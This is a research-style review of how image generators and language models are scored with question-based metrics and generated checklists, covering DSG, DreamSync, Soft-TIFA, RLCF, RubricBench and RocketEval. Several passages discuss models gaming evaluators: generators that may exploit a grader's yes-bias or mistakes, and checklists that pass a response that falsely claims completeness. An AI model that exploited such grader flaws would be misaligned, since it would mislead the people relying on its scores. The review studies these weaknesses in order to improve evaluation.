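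These errors mostly raise the generators' scores. Cho and colleagues graded the three generators on DSG-1k, their benchmark of 1,060 prompts from ten sources, first using PaLI's answers and then using human answers to the same questions. The asterisks mark Google's variants of two published models.

| Generator | Score from PaLI | Score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 80.5 | 59.1 |
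| MUSE* | 83.4 | 63.1 |
| Imagen* | 83.9 | 66.2 |

PaLI ranks the generators in the same order as people do, but its scores are about 20 points too high and differ less between generators. On prompts by real users of image generators, the gap was over 40 points, with Stable Diffusion scoring 89.7 with PaLI and 46.9 with people. Part of the gap comes from the prompts, which ask for images that are "highly detailed", "elegant" or "8k". People disagree about whether an image meets such vague requirements, and splitting the prompt into small questions doesn't make them clearer.

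### Can a model guess the answers without the image?

If every expected answer is yes, a program that always answers "yes" gets a perfect score. In *What makes a good metric?*, Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024) raised this problem as part of a broader criticism of CLIPScore, TIFA, DSG and VPEval, a related method that adds an object detector and a text reader. They generated new questions with Llama 2 and had BLIP-2 answer them about images from four generator versions. The image prompts came from COCO and from Winoground, a set of captions that test word order and composition.

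On COCO, the expected answer was "yes" for 99.7% of TIFA's yes/no questions and all of DSG's, and it was the first choice for 94.0% of TIFA's multiple-choice questions. VQA models are known to favour "yes" and the first choice, so a pass may reflect this bias instead of the image, and a "no" is more informative. The GPT-4 grading mistakes that Qin and colleagues printed from InFoBench also leaned toward "yes", so the problem isn't limited to images.

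As one remedy, Ross and colleagues suggest including questions whose correct answer is no. For the red dog on a blue sofa, these could be "Is the dog blue?" and "Is the sofa red?" A model that always answers yes would then score 5/7 instead of 5/5, or 1/2 if the correct answer to half the questions were no.

They also removed or scrambled parts of each method to find out what the scores depend on. Four changes are informative:

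- With a random image in place of the right one, every score fell sharply.
- With the words of each question or caption in random order, every score fell, CLIPScore's least.
- With CLIP choosing the answers instead of a VQA model, scores fell about as much as with scrambled words.
- With a text-only model that saw no image, the scores were only slightly below those of the VQA model.

The last result is the most damaging, because it means that a model can guess most of the expected answers from the questions alone. The VQA model does still use the image, however. A text-only model would give the same answers for every image of a given prompt, so every generator would get the same score, but the actual DSG scores on COCO ranged from 55.4 for GLIDE, the weakest generator, to 81.5 for the best. The random-image result also shows that the VQA model responds to what is in the picture. It seems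 fair to conclude that the absolute scores are inflated, as they were in Cho and colleagues' comparison with people, but that differences between generators are still informative.

Some of the other arguments are weaker. On COCO, the correlation between the number of questions and the scores was stronger than -0.9, and Ross and colleagues take this to suggest that the question-writing step alone might be enough to infer the score. A strong relationship isn't surprising, because longer prompts are harder. The number of questions is also the same for every generator, so it can't replace an evaluation that compares them. The relationship was much less consistent on Winoground.

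Ross and colleagues also found that the scores correlated strongly with the length of the COCO prompts but almost not at all with "visual properties", which were the concreteness and imageability of the words in the prompt and the share of words that name a standard object category. All of these properties describe the prompt, so even a metric that scored every image correctly might not correlate with them. This test therefore can't show whether the metrics use the image.

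Images from the best generator scored higher than real photographs with the same captions (81.5 versus 79.2 for DSG on COCO). The photographs may have scored lower because they are more crowded and harder to interpret, but the result makes a high score difficult to take at face value. TIFA, VPEval and DSG also had medium to strong correlations with each other, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. Ross and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Saxon and colleagues, which found that these more elaborate methods may not outperform simpler ones like CLIPScore.

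### DreamSync, training on the images that pass

A score that is too high for every image can still be useful in training if it ranks better images above worse ones. *DreamSync* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to improve a generator by training it on its own best images, without human labels or reinforcement learning.

First, PaLM 2 wrote 28,250 prompts and about ten questions for each, then removed questions with no clear answer. The generator made eight images per prompt. BLIP-2 answered the questions about each image, and VILA rated how attractive it was. An image passed if BLIP-2 gave the expected answer to at least 90% of the questions and VILA scored it at least 0.6. If several images for a prompt passed, DreamSync kept the most attractive, and if none passed, it skipped the prompt. In the first round, just over a quarter of the prompts yielded an image that passed.

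Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator on the selected images with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The improved generator made new images for the next round, and more of them passed. The gains became small after three rounds. The generator has to succeed at least occasionally for this to work, because a prompt with no acceptable image adds no training data.

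They applied it to SDXL, then the leading open generator, and to the older Stable Diffusion v1.4. "All questions passed" is strict success.

| Generator | TIFA pass rate | All questions passed | DSG-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 83.5 | 45.5 | 83.4 |
| SDXL with DreamSync | 85.2 | 49.2 | 86.3 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 76.6 | 33.6 | 72.0 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 with DreamSync | 77.6 | 35.3 | 73.2 |

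DreamSync's gains are modest but consistent. It also raised SDXL's VILA score from 60.9 to 64.3. Two reinforcement learning methods, DPOK and DDPO, did less well on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They changed the TIFA pass rate by at most 0.2 points and lowered the DSG-1k score to 70.3 and 70.0, respectively.

BLIP-2 both selected the training images and graded the TIFA results, so the generator could have learned to exploit BLIP-2's mistakes. To check this, Sun and colleagues regraded SDXL's TIFA images with PaLI, and the pass rate still rose, from 90.1 to 92.0. The DSG-1k scores in the table come from PaLI as well. But PaLI also answers yes too often, so human evaluation was a more important check.

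In the first human study, raters chose which of two images matched the prompt better, and they often disagreed. In the second, three raters answered about eight DSG questions for each of 1,060 prompts, and SDXL's score rose from 70.9% to 74.3%. The 3.4-point gain is close to the 2.9 points measured with PaLI, although PaLI's scores were about 12 points higher than the raters'. This is good evidence that an inflated score can still measure an improvement fairly well.

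Sun and colleagues also tested the two filters separately, with one round of training on SDXL. Filtering with the questions alone raised the TIFA pass rate from 83.5 to 84.8, and filtering with VILA alone raised it to 83.8. Using both gave 84.7 and the highest VILA score, so also selecting for attractive images barely reduced faithfulness. Some errors persisted through every round of training. For "the eye of the planet Jupiter", SDXL drew a human eye, and training added more of Jupiter's features without producing a correct picture.

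### Redrawing what is missing

DreamSync reduces the answers to a score and discards the information about which questions failed. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes a Scene?*, use that information to correct an individual image. They generate the image from a scene graph, a list of objects and the relations between them, and then a model that handles both text and images answers questions about it.

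The questions about objects are yes/no, such as "Is there a sports ball in the image?" Relations get multiple choice. For a person and a ball, the choices might be kicking, throwing, holding and no visible relationship. A model that favours "yes" can't pass these by habit, although it might still favour the first choice. The final score is a weighted average of the share of correct objects and the share of correct relations:

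SGScore = α · object recall + (1 − α) · relation recall

The failed questions then form a smaller graph of what is missing. The generator makes a second image from this graph alone, and a tool called IP-Adapter combines the original prompt, the first image and the second image into a final image. If the ball is missing, for example, the second image shows the ball, and the final image should contain it along with everything that was already right.

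Chen and colleagues report clear improvements, particularly in complex scenes. They again measure improvement by having a model answer questions about the image. If the same model finds the faults and grades the correction, its failure to recognise an object could cause needless changes, and a missing object that it wrongly detects would never be added.

### Scores for the generators of 2026

The comparisons of TIFA and DSG scores with human judgments used generators from 2023 or earlier. They don't establish that the scores work for current images, in which the remaining errors are subtler. VQA models have also improved, so the scores could now match human judgments better or worse than before. *DynEval* (2026), an evaluation framework, targets failures that existing automatic graders often miss or score inconsistently.

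Some researchers now use the older scores as a reference for testing new graders. *T2I-Eval-R1* (2025) trains an image grader with reinforcement learning and uses TIFA's question-based judgments as one of its three tests. The grader would lose points on that test for disagreeing with TIFA, even where TIFA was wrong.

Kamath and colleagues' *GenEval 2* (2025) addresses what they call "benchmark drift", in which a fixed test becomes a poor measure as generators change. Its official score, Soft-TIFA, gives each question a graded score instead of a pass or fail, then takes the geometric mean of these scores. For the picture without a dog, suppose the dog question scores 0.05 and the other four score 0.95 each. The ordinary average is 0.77, but the geometric mean is 0.53. One very low score lowers the result sharply, and a zero makes it zero, so the measure behaves partly like a pass rate and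 partly like strict success.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, used Soft-TIFA to test new ways of training current generators, including Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-klein. One method they compared was reinforcement learning with the share of satisfied questions as the reward. It failed in their experiments, which allowed only one image per prompt. This type of training, like GRPO, needs several outputs per prompt, so the failure isn't evidence against question-based rewards when more images per prompt are allowed. Their more general objection is that a single reward, like DreamSync's filter, discards information about which requirement failed and how to fix it.

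Earlier researchers had tried to keep this information by using a vision-language model as a critic. The critic examines a failed image and writes an improved prompt, and the generator learns to produce from the original prompt what it would have produced from the improved one. But critics also add details the user didn't request. If the user asks for four brown monkeys and gets three, the critic may correct the number but also put the monkeys on a mossy log in golden light. The critic in these experiments typically expanded 10-word prompts to between 22 and 25 words, and it added a setting or lighting in 59% to 74% of cases.

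The generator learns these additions too. Li and colleagues measured this by telling the critic to mention a warm sunset in every improved prompt. With two earlier methods of this kind, the share of images from the generator SD3.5-M that had sunset light rose from 2.2% to over 80%.

Their solution, Hindsight Twins, has the critic write one description with a gap in it. One copy states the correction ("four monkeys") and the other the error ("three monkeys"), and everything else is identical. In simplified form, the training target is:

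target = v(user's prompt) + λ · w · [v(corrected copy) − v(faulty copy)]

Here v is the generator's prediction of how to turn a noisy image into a finished one, λ sets the strength of the correction, and w gives more weight to the early stages, when the layout takes shape. The log and the light appear in both copies, so the subtraction largely cancels them and leaves the change in number. The share of sunset images stayed below 4%.

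On prompts that the generators hadn't trained on, this raised the Soft-TIFA score by 11.4 points for Qwen-Image-2512, 11.1 for SD3.5-M and 1.9 for FLUX.2-klein. The official judge and the critic are both Qwen models, so Li and colleagues also graded the images with InternVL, a judge from another family, and with the original GenEval's object detector. These checks address bias towards a single model family, but they don't replace human ratings, since models from different families can share a tendency to answer yes.

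One of the two earlier methods also did well on Soft-TIFA, gaining about 7 points on Qwen-Image-2512 and 9.5 on SD3.5-M with the ordinary critic, even though it replaced plain backgrounds with unrequested scenery. Questions taken from a prompt check whether the requested things are present. Extra scenery, such as a mossy log, doesn't make any of those answers wrong, so a generator can add it to every picture without lowering its score.

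## How language models write checklists, and which method works better

Writing InFoBench's items by hand was slow, so later researchers had a language model write the questions, as TIFA's team had done for images. Each group used its own code, prompts and scoring, which made the methods hard to compare. Zhou and Tan released their AutoChecklist library in March 2026 to bring these methods together. Each pipeline has a generator that writes the items, optional refiners that clean them up, and a scorer. The parts are interchangeable, so a user can run two generators on the same data and score the results the same way.

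### Five kinds of generator

AutoChecklist sorts published methods into five kinds. Two write a checklist for each input, and three write one for a whole dataset.

| Generator | Checklist for | What the model works from |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One input | The instruction, sometimes with a reference answer |
| Contrastive | One input | Better and worse responses to the instruction |
| Inductive | A dataset | A collection of comments, such as user feedback |
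| Deductive | A dataset | Quality dimensions that experts have defined, such as coherence |
| Interactive | A dataset | Records of people and models thinking aloud as they evaluate |

The dataset generators suit collections whose inputs all ask for much the same thing. In one of Zhou and Tan's tests, the inductive generator read 1,000 sentences of reviewers' criticism of research papers and turned the common complaints into questions for grading authors' replies. A checklist made this way can't include a requirement that appears in only one instruction, such as a word limit or a banned word. Direct and contrastive generation, which account for seven of the library's ten ready-made pipelines, can include such requirements.

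### Direct generation

In direct generation, a model reads the instruction and writes the checklist in one step. The usual example is TICK, a 2024 method by Cook and colleagues. According to later papers, its prompt turns an instruction into yes/no questions without using a reference answer, and a judge then answers the questions to give an unweighted pass rate.

Dash and colleagues print a complete prompt of this kind, which they gave to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. After the instruction come these directions:

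- Write an "exhaustive" checklist of yes/no questions for deciding whether a response is completely correct.
- The answers should be yes if and only if the response is correct.
- Consider edge cases.
- Leave out any question that isn't absolutely essential, even if a yes would suggest a better response.
- Put the questions in order of importance.
- Output a numbered list and nothing else.

The word "exhaustive" is meant to prevent missing items, and the rule about essential questions should exclude spurious ones like "Is the response engaging?" for the Paris instruction. But the prompt doesn't require atomic items, so the model can still combine the bullet count and the topic in one question. The order of the items doesn't affect the reward, because every item counts equally.

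*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a study of models playing assigned characters, uses a prompt for writing checklists that bars unrealistically ambitious items and items that any coherent response would pass. *RefineBench* (2025), a benchmark for revising answers, includes a reference answer in its prompt. This helps when the instruction doesn't reveal what a correct response contains, as with a factual question. But it can also lead the model to write items that describe the reference answer instead of the task, so the prompt has the model work out what made the reference answer good, and not merely ask whether particular content appears.

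Viswanathan and colleagues see a more basic weakness in direct generation: the items may only repeat the instruction. If a user asks for a persuasive letter, "Is the letter persuasive?" is faithful to the instruction, but the judge still has to answer the same vague question.

### Candidate-based generation

Viswanathan and colleagues define a requirement as any aspect of an instruction whose absence causes a response to fail. Their candidate-based method, a form of contrastive generation, looks for these aspects in actual responses:

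1. Four small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, respond to the instruction. Their responses vary in quality.
2. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the responses and writes a checklist of all the ways they might fail.
3. The larger model gives each item an importance weight from 0 to 100.

Suppose one of the small models answers the Paris instruction with three good bullet points and then adds a closing paragraph. A writer given this response may add an item on whether the response contains anything besides the bullet points. A writer working from the instruction alone could easily overlook this item, but including it could also be a mistake, since the user may not mind a closing paragraph.

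The checklists that Viswanathan and colleagues print show the same thing. For the request "make a sentence with 'dense'", one item asks whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and another whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75). The user didn't mention grammar but surely expects it. Another user asks how dyspraxia, a disorder of coordination, affects incident command in the fire service. One item asks whether the text explains this (weight 100). Four more, with weights of 75 to 90, concern logical flow, covering multiple effects, irrelevant information and conciseness, though nothing in the question calls for a concise answer. The item closest to the user's question therefore has less than a quarter of the total weight.

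Using this method, they wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They also added one item, with a weight of 100, to every checklist because in early experiments the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. To satisfy this item, a response must address the request directly, without off-topic material, and its tone must suit the context. The fix is sensible, but the item isn't atomic because it combines two criteria in one question.

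AutoChecklist's version of contrastive generation can skip the first step if the user already has pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The model then bases the checklist items on the differences between the preferred and rejected responses.

### Rating the checklists themselves

Viswanathan and colleagues used the 72B model to write checklists for InFoBench's 500 instructions with each method. GPT-4o rated all the checklists without being told which method had produced them. The researchers also rated the checklists for 50 instructions from the Easy Set themselves. All figures in the table are percentages.

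| Quality | Manual, candidate-based | Manual, direct | GPT-4o, candidate-based | GPT-4o, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 56.0 | 38.0 | 51.2 | 40.6 |
| Naturalness | 93.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| Objectivity | 91.9 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Atomicity | 90.0 | 68.0 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| Comprehensiveness | 82.0 | 74.0 | 64.8 | 69.2 |

Direct generation produces slightly more natural checklists, meaning that the instruction more often entails the items. This is expected, since the model is given only the instruction. Candidate-based checklists are more objective and atomic, and both the manual raters and GPT-4o prefer them overall. The manual raters preferred 28 candidate-based checklists and 19 direct ones, a difference that could be due to chance, but GPT-4o's preference is based on ten times as many instructions.

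The paper describes the two evaluations as showing consistent trends, but they disagree about comprehensiveness. Using candidate responses raises comprehensiveness by 8 points in the manual ratings and lowers it by 4.4 points in GPT-4o's. The choice of instructions may explain this. Easy Set instructions are short, so examples of failure may reveal expectations the user left unstated. Hard Set instructions state many requirements, and a model that focuses on visible failures may skip a requirement that every candidate met. GPT-4o may also apply a different standard from the manual raters. Its ratings for the same 50 instructions would help distinguish these explanations.

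The atomicity ratings also raise doubts about GPT-4o as a rater. The researchers found a large difference in atomicity between the methods, whereas GPT-4o judged nearly every checklist atomic. The difference in instructions could explain some of this disagreement, but GPT-4o probably also misses items that combine two requirements.

### Training on each kind of checklist

A more practical test is to train a model with each kind of checklist and compare the results. Viswanathan and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using checklist scores to choose the preferred response in each training pair.

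| Checklists used in training | IFEval, average | InFoBench | FollowBench, soft | FollowBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 71.4 |
| Direct | 75.8 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Candidate-based | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 75.3 |

(The paper prints 76.9 as the IFEval average for direct generation, but the four scores behind it average 75.8.)

Training with either kind of checklist added about 6 points on InFoBench. On IFEval, direct checklists made the model slightly worse, while candidate-based checklists made it slightly better. Candidate-based checklists also did better on both FollowBench measures. The IFEval changes are small, and the researchers warn that scores on that benchmark vary somewhat between their trained models. The FollowBench results make it less likely that the whole advantage is noise.

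Viswanathan and colleagues offer two explanations. Training may need the more detailed and objective items that candidate responses help to produce. Alternatively, the original model had already been trained extensively to follow instructions, so it may learn little from a checklist that mostly restates the instruction, while a list of typical failures contains more new information.

The InFoBench result is consistent with either explanation. Experts wrote that benchmark's checklist items from what each instruction explicitly requests, much as a direct generator does, so direct checklists may suit it well.

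### AutoChecklist's test, with the opposite result

Zhou and Tan compared direct and contrastive generation on 100 response pairs from RewardBench. Direct generation used TICK's method, and contrastive generation used a version of RLCF's method without a reference answer. GPT-5-mini wrote a checklist for each prompt, and GPT-5 used it to score both responses.

| Generator | Preferred response scored higher | Rejected response scored higher | Tie | Average lead of preferred response |
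|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75 | 10 | 15 | 0.286 |
| Contrastive | 70 | 16 | 14 | 0.228 |

The test was meant to establish that both methods do better than chance, and they clearly do. Direct generation scored higher, but a difference of five pairs in 100 is too small to show that it is better. In the study of authors' replies to reviewers, which used another 100 examples, checklist scores correlated slightly more with the reviewers' ratings under direct generation (0.253) than under the contrastive method (0.219).

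Even if the difference is real, it doesn't contradict the training result, because the two tests place different demands on a checklist. In many RewardBench comparisons, one response is plainly better, and a checklist that restates the instruction may be enough to identify it. In RLCF, both responses come from the same 7B model, so the differences are often subtler, and the model then learns from whichever response scores higher on the checklist. Viswanathan and colleagues found that specialised reward models beat checklist scores on RewardBench but were generally less useful for training. A small lead on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence about which checklists to train on.

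The source of the candidates could matter too. RLCF's candidates came from the same model family as the policy, and one was the same size. Their failures probably resemble the policy's, which would make the resulting items especially useful for training it. But a rejected response in RewardBench can fail in ways that none of the candidates did.

The models that wrote the checklists also differed. GPT-5-mini is much newer than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and may be able to anticipate common failures without seeing examples. If so, candidate responses would improve its checklists less. Neither paper reports a test of both methods with both models on the same task.

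For training a small model, the evidence favours candidate-based generation, although it comes from one model family and one set of instructions. For evaluation, nothing here justifies producing extra responses to every instruction. The choice of model to write the checklists also matters. Dash and colleagues used direct generation throughout and still trained better models when a stronger model wrote the checklists.

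### Missing and invented items

Both methods can produce bad checklists. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected human-written checklists for 1,147 pairs of responses to measure how often models miss what people consider important. ("Rubric" is a common name for a checklist in this literature, though some rubrics have graded or negative items.) Two annotators each wrote items from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only the items the annotators agreed on. Most of the final checklists have four to six items.

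The team then compared these with the output of five published methods. All five used the instruction but no responses, so the comparison doesn't test candidate-based generation.

| Method | Items per checklist | Human items recovered | Generated items matching no human item |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
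| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

Even the best method missed almost half of the human items. Longer checklists generally recovered more, but most of the extra items didn't match any human item. Zhang and colleagues call the last column a "hallucination rate", but that name is too harsh. Annotators included only essential conditions, so a reasonable but minor item counts as a hallucination. A 15-item checklist that matched each of five human items once would still have a rate of 67%.

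The missing items have more serious consequences. One user in RubricBench asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB "to handle all the cases", which isn't feasible. The human checklist requires the response to admit this and define a supported subset. The generated checklist requires the response to handle "all the cases" and to use particular programming tools that the user never mentioned. An honest response with limited scope therefore fails, while one that falsely claims to be complete passes. Another user asked for the savings on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human items reward asking for the rate, while the generated ones reward a calculation based on a guess.

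Candidate-based generation would help in these cases only if at least one candidate handled the problem properly or the checklist writer recognised that all of them had failed. For example, four small models could easily all guess an interest rate.

To estimate how much these faults affect the judges' choices, Zhang and colleagues had the same judges choose between the responses using generated checklists and then using human ones. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human preference in 58.0% of pairs with its own checklists and 85.3% with the human checklists. The gap was between 22 and 28 points for all seven judges. It may well be smaller on ordinary data, because the team deliberately made the pairs difficult by selecting many in which the worse response is longer or better formatted.

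All seven judges in RubricBench did better on average with their own checklists than with no checklist, by 2 to 19 points. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), warns that a generated rubric may do more harm than having none, and the SQL example shows that this can happen for individual instructions.

A checklist can also include a criterion but state it so loosely that an incorrect response passes. *RubricArmor* (2026) distinguishes this flaw from omitting a criterion, which leaves a factual error unchecked. For the Paris instruction, "Does the response use bullet points?" would be too loose, because a response with four bullet points, the wrong number, would pass.

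### Merged items and wrong weights

Merging items makes a checklist worse but raises its score on some measures of quality. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics by deleting, duplicating, merging or rewriting some of the criteria, then measured what changed. Merging raised the average relevance of the criteria by 1.5 standard deviations, and merging more of them raised it further. A merged item covers more of the task, so it looks more relevant than either of its parts. A system that selects items for their average relevance will therefore tend to favour merged ones. Aich and colleagues recommend always reporting the number of items alongside such scores.

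Splitting an item too finely increases the number of items in a checklist, and direct prompts that demand an exhaustive list may encourage this. *RubricRAG* (2026), which retrieves background knowledge to help a model write rubrics, measures redundancy among the generated criteria separately from missed and invented ones. The separate measure is useful because two overlapping items can both match the same reference item, so neither would count as invented.

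Explicit weights can also be wrong. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in the expert rubrics with votes on which criteria were essential. Of the 48 rubrics they could score, 10 gave more weight overall to the less essential criteria. GPT-5.5 cast the votes, playing five expert characters, so some of these disagreements may be the model's mistakes. Still, the experts' weights agreed only weakly with the votes (an average correlation of 0.195), which suggests that importance is hard for both people and models to judge reliably.

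### Refining a checklist

Zhou and Tan's library includes four refiners, each for a different fault:

- The Deduplicator finds items with similar meanings and has a language model merge them.
- The Tagger removes items that lack a chosen quality, such as being specific enough.
- The UnitTester checks that a language model can actually apply each item.
- The Selector searches for a set of items that scores well on a chosen objective without becoming too long.

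Most published methods for single instructions skip these steps, but the dataset generators usually include them. Refinement can introduce faults. For example, if the Deduplicator merges two questions that are related but not equivalent, the merged question may no longer be atomic.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) describes a benchmark for systems that research a question and write a report, with three to five checklist items per query. Gemini 2.5 Flash filtered out items that were incomplete, ambiguous or irrelevant to the report. This kind of filter can remove invented items but can't add missing ones.

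*Rubricon* (2026) includes a step for adding missing criteria to a rubric. A model is given a list of components that the rubric may lack. It skips any that the rubric already covers and any that are vague, purely stylistic or outside the task. It keeps concrete ones, such as a specific value, a caveat or an edge case, and splits any that contain several independent requirements. New criteria must also assess whether the answer is right, not how the response reached it, because there are usually several valid routes to the same answer.

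These rules cover most of the common faults, but a model has to apply them, and models are not very good at diagnosing checklists. Aich and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 their rubrics and asked it to name the fault, if there was one. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A refiner with the same tendency would often change checklists that had nothing wrong with them. A simple statistical classifier was right 75.0% of the time, but it compared each damaged rubric's measurements with those of the sound original, which a user with a newly generated checklist doesn't have.

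Repeated refinement barely helped in RubricBench either. Zhang and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then 58.2% with further rounds, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 46.7% to 45.7%. Generating more checklists for the same instruction helped little more. Accuracy rose steadily when judges received more of the human-written items, with Gemini 3 Flash going from 75.4% with two items to 85.3% with eight. A model that revises its own checklist has no new information about what it overlooked. CheckEval, which recovered the most human items of the five methods, starts from general criteria that people have chosen.

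## Whether a checklist makes a model judge agree better with people

InFoBench's experts agreed with each other more when they graded with checklists. Researchers have tested whether checklists also help model judges. Some measure whether a judge agrees better with people, some whether different judges agree better with each other, and some whether a model trained on the judge's scores improves more. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. For example, judges that all tend to answer yes will agree with each other even when they are wrong.

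### Using a checklist only when the judge is unsure

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, measured agreement with people. They suspected that a judge needs a checklist only when its verdicts are inconsistent, so they tested this procedure:

1. The judge evaluates a case ten times without a checklist, giving its reasons before each verdict.
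2. The researchers measure how inconsistent the ten verdicts are. For a choice between two responses, they count the votes for the less popular one, so a 7–3 split scores 3. For a rating from 1 to 5, they use the standard deviation.
3. If the inconsistency is at least a threshold k, the judge evaluates the case again with a checklist. It answers each item with yes, no or "n/a", then gives its verdict.

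A low k means the judge uses checklists often. In comparisons, the judge uses a checklist after a single dissenting vote when k = 1, but only after an even split when k = 5.

GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways. For the baseline, it was prompted to write concise, precise questions, and it produced an average of 4.6 per checklist in the comparison task. For "specify", it was also told to consider the expected answers, so a question could be whether a derivative simplifies to 4x + 5. One variant had half as many questions as the baseline, and another had 1.5 times as many. For "self-refine", GPT-4o criticised and rewrote its own checklist, and for "ticking", it used TICK's prompt without the examples.

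The judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They chose between the two responses in each of 885 pairs from LLMBar, a dataset that includes pairs designed to mislead judges, and rated 250 responses from InFoBench.

Eight judges and six methods gave 48 combinations for each task. Selective use of checklists made a statistically significant difference in 20 of them for comparisons and in none for ratings. Chance alone would produce two or three, so the result for comparisons is real, but it depends heavily on the judge. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B benefited with all six methods, Qwen2.5-7B with five and Qwen2.5-32B with three. The other four judges didn't benefit significantly with any. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since Gemma-2-27B was among those four.

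The type of checklist mattered less in comparisons than in ratings. In comparisons, having no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges. In ratings, every judge's best and worst options were both checklists, so a poorly chosen checklist could be worse than none. No method was best in every case. Some of these rankings are probably noise, and the paper lists the same method as both best and worst for Gemma-2-27B's ratings.

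The consistency of the human scores may explain why the two tasks came out so differently. LLMBar's annotators agreed on over 90% of pairs, while the experts' overall scores used for InFoBench were much less consistent, and even a perfect judge can't closely match inconsistent scores. The difference isn't explained by open-ended tasks, which Furuhashi and colleagues suggest make evaluation unstable, because most of the tasks they classified in both datasets were open-ended.

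### Items that don't track human scores

Furuhashi and colleagues then removed checklist items one at a time and had Qwen2.5-7B grade the responses again. They calculated the effect of each removal as follows:

effect = |human score − score with all items| − |human score − score without this item|

A positive effect means that removing the item made the judge agree better with people, and the paper calls such an item "negative". In checklists that had clearly reduced agreement with people, about 42% of the items were negative on LLMBar and 41% on InFoBench, though most had only a small effect.

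The team read the 204 negative items with the largest effects and considered more than 85% of them usable. Of those, 77% overlapped with human-written criteria. The researchers conclude that the human scores may be inconsistent, since people can consider a requirement important and then give it little weight in an overall score.

Another explanation is that the removal test is unreliable for single items. One task in the paper is to make an email requesting a day off more professional. Several checklists include the same question, "Does the rewritten email maintain a professional tone throughout?" It counts as positive in the baseline checklist, negative in the "ticking" checklist and neither in the "specify" checklist. The label must therefore depend on the other items in the checklist or on random variation in the judge's scores. Deleting every negative item would remove many sound questions.

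### Showing the judge a checklist or counting the answers

The judge in these experiments answers the checklist items but still chooses its own verdict. *WildBench* (2024), a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, also leaves the verdict to the judge. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote five to ten items for each request, and people revised them. According to *RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the checklist guides GPT-4o, which writes an analysis of the response and then gives it a score from 1 to 10 rather than counting the satisfied items.

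This lets the judge penalise a serious fault that the checklist missed, or ignore an item that doesn't matter, but it makes the score harder to trace. The response about Paris that uses the word "travel" has a pass rate of 2/3, while a guided judge could reasonably give it a 4 or an 8. WildBench uses checklists as part of a prompt, so its scores aren't evidence for or against pass rates.

Wei and colleagues do use the answers to calculate a score, because they want small, cheap models to work as judges. They first investigated why such models judge badly. On WildBench, Qwen2-1.5B's verdicts matched GPT-4o's 40.1% of the time when it scored responses directly and 36.4% when it wrote an analysis first. When it received GPT-4o's analysis instead, agreement rose to 70.3%. Part of that increase is circular, because GPT-4o supplied both the analysis and the verdicts used for comparison. But agreement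 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also rose, from 40.6% with direct scoring to 58.2%, so a small model can apparently apply a good analysis that it couldn't have written.

Small judges were also inconsistent. When Qwen2-1.5B answered the same checklist questions three times, its answers varied on more than half of them. Earlier answers in a conversation also affected later ones, and the effect increased with the number of earlier questions.

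RocketEval addresses these problems in three steps:

1. GPT-4o writes a checklist of five to ten questions for each instruction. This happens once, however many responses there are to grade.
2. The small judge answers each question separately. RocketEval uses the model's probability of answering yes instead of a single sampled answer. For example, log-probabilities of -0.25 for "yes" and -1.27 for "no" give e^(-0.25)/(e^(-0.25) + e^(-1.27)), or about 0.74.
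3. The final score is the average over the items. If human ratings are available, a statistical model can instead learn how to combine the items to match them.

Wei and colleagues report that RocketEval, with Gemma-2-2B as the judge, ranks models with a correlation of 0.965 with human preferences. They describe this as comparable to GPT-4o, at 2% of the cost in large evaluations. This is impressive for such a small judge, but errors on individual responses tend to average out when ranking whole models. RocketEval's checklists missed most of the human-written items in RubricBench, so a checklist good enough to rank models may still overlook what matters most in a particular response.

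### Agreement between judges

Two judges can score the same response quite differently, so a model's result may depend on which judge grades it. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tried to reduce this problem and tested 12 judges. Its checklists are written for a task, not for an individual instruction. People divide a quality such as fluency into parts, such as grammar and readability, and write a few yes/no questions about each. GPT-4o then adds questions and filters out any that are redundant or off-topic. The results therefore support yes/no questions in general, but instruction-specific checklists only indirectly.

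The table compares CheckEval with G-Eval, in which the judge rates each quality on a numerical scale. It shows agreement among all 12 judges on news summaries (SummEval) and dialogue responses (Topical-Chat). Krippendorff's alpha is on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Dataset | Measure | G-Eval | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.09 | 0.48 |
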